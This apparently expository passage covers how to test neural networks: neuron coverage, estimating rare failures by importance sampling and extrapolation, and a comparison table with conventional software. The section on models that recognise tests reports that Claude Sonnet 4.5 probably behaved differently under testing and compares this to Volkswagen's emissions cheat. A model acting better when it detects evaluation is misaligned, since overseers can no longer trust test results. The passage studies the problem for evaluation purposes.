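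Random tests can easily miss rare failures in conventional software too. For example, random inputs would hardly ever find the division bug. But programmers can read the code, notice a division and test it with zero. They can also measure which parts of the program their tests have missed.

### Neuron coverage

In 2017 researchers proposed a similar measure for neural networks called neuron coverage, which is the share of neurons whose activation exceeds some threshold in at least one test. They hoped to find faults in the neurons that earlier tests had left inactive.

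A network with two neurons shows why neuron coverage is only weakly linked to finding faults. Let $a = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_1)$ and $b = \mathrm{ReLU}(x_2)$, and let the output be $a + b$, which must never exceed 1. The tests (1, 0) and (0, 1) both pass, and together they activate both neurons, so coverage is 100 percent. But the input (1, 1) gives 2. It activates both neurons at once, a combination that neither test tried, and a network with $n$ neurons has up to $2^n$ combinations of active and inactive neurons.

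In experiments, tests designed to raise neuron coverage have not reliably found more faults, and some have found fewer. The threshold for counting a neuron as activated is also arbitrary. If it is low, a modest collection of varied text may activate nearly every neuron in a language model, much as one request runs nearly every line of the model's code.

### Estimating rare outputs

Evaluators can sometimes measure the probability of a failure that is too rare to show up in a sample. The probability of one exact answer is the product of the probabilities that the model assigns to its tokens. If a destructive command has 20 tokens, each with probability 0.5, the model will write it about once in a million attempts. Evaluators can calculate this from one run, but they would probably need hundreds of thousands of runs to see the command by chance. The method does not work for harmful advice,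 because a model can word it in countless ways.

Another method, importance sampling, tests risky prompts more often than users send them and corrects for this afterwards. If $p(x)$ is how often prompt $x$ occurs in real use, $q(x)$ how often it occurs in the tests, and $F(x)$ the probability that it leads to a failure, the overall failure rate is

$$\sum_x p(x)F(x) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\right]$$

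Suppose one request in 10,000 asks an agent to delete old files. An ordinary sample of 10,000 requests would contain about one such request. If an evaluator instead tests 10,000 deletion requests and sees 50 failures, the failure rate for these requests is about 0.5 percent. They would therefore cause about one failure per two million uses overall, or about 50 a day at 100 million uses a day. This estimate is much more precise than one from the ordinary sample, but evaluators can only test this way for dangers they have thought of.

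Evaluators can also extrapolate from a small sample of prompts to a much larger one. If the worst of 100 prompts has a one in a billion chance of causing a failure, and the worst of 10,000 has a one in 10 million chance, the same trend would give the worst of 100 million prompts a one in 1,000 chance. This only works if failures become gradually more likely from prompt to prompt. If one unusual phrase triggers the failure and similar phrases do nothing, evaluators can't predict the failure from a sample without that phrase.

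### Models that recognise tests

Testing can also mislead when a model behaves differently because it recognises a test, as Claude Sonnet 4.5 probably did. Suppose a model recognises 99.9 percent of tests and always behaves well in those. If it passes 10,000 tests, only about 10 of them show how it behaves in ordinary use, so the upper limit on its failure rate is about 26 percent instead of 0.03 percent.

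Conventional software can also behave differently when it detects a test. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to reduce their emissions during laboratory tests, which researchers later confirmed by finding the responsible code in the engine software. For a language model, evaluators can make tests more realistic, replay real conversations, or look in the activations for signs that the model recognises the test. None of these methods can yet show that a model has not recognised a test.

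The following table compares what investigators can usually achieve with conventional software and with large networks:

| Task | Conventional software | Large neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Reproduction | Usually exact with the same version and input, though timing faults come and go | Usually a failure rate over many runs; exact replay requires the same model, random seed, software and batch conditions |
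| Localisation | A trace often leads to a line of code | Interventions find activations that affect an output, but several explanations may fit |
| Cause | Version history often leads to the faulty change and the reason for it | Edited prompts can identify triggers; tracing a cause to training requires retraining, which is rarely affordable at full size |
| Repair | Engineers change the code and rerun the tests | Developers change the prompt, the harness or the training, then measure failure rates and side effects |
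| Guarantee | Proofs of full specifications for a few programs, and of narrower properties for many more | Proofs of narrow properties for small networks, statistical limits for large ones, and proofs about the code around them |
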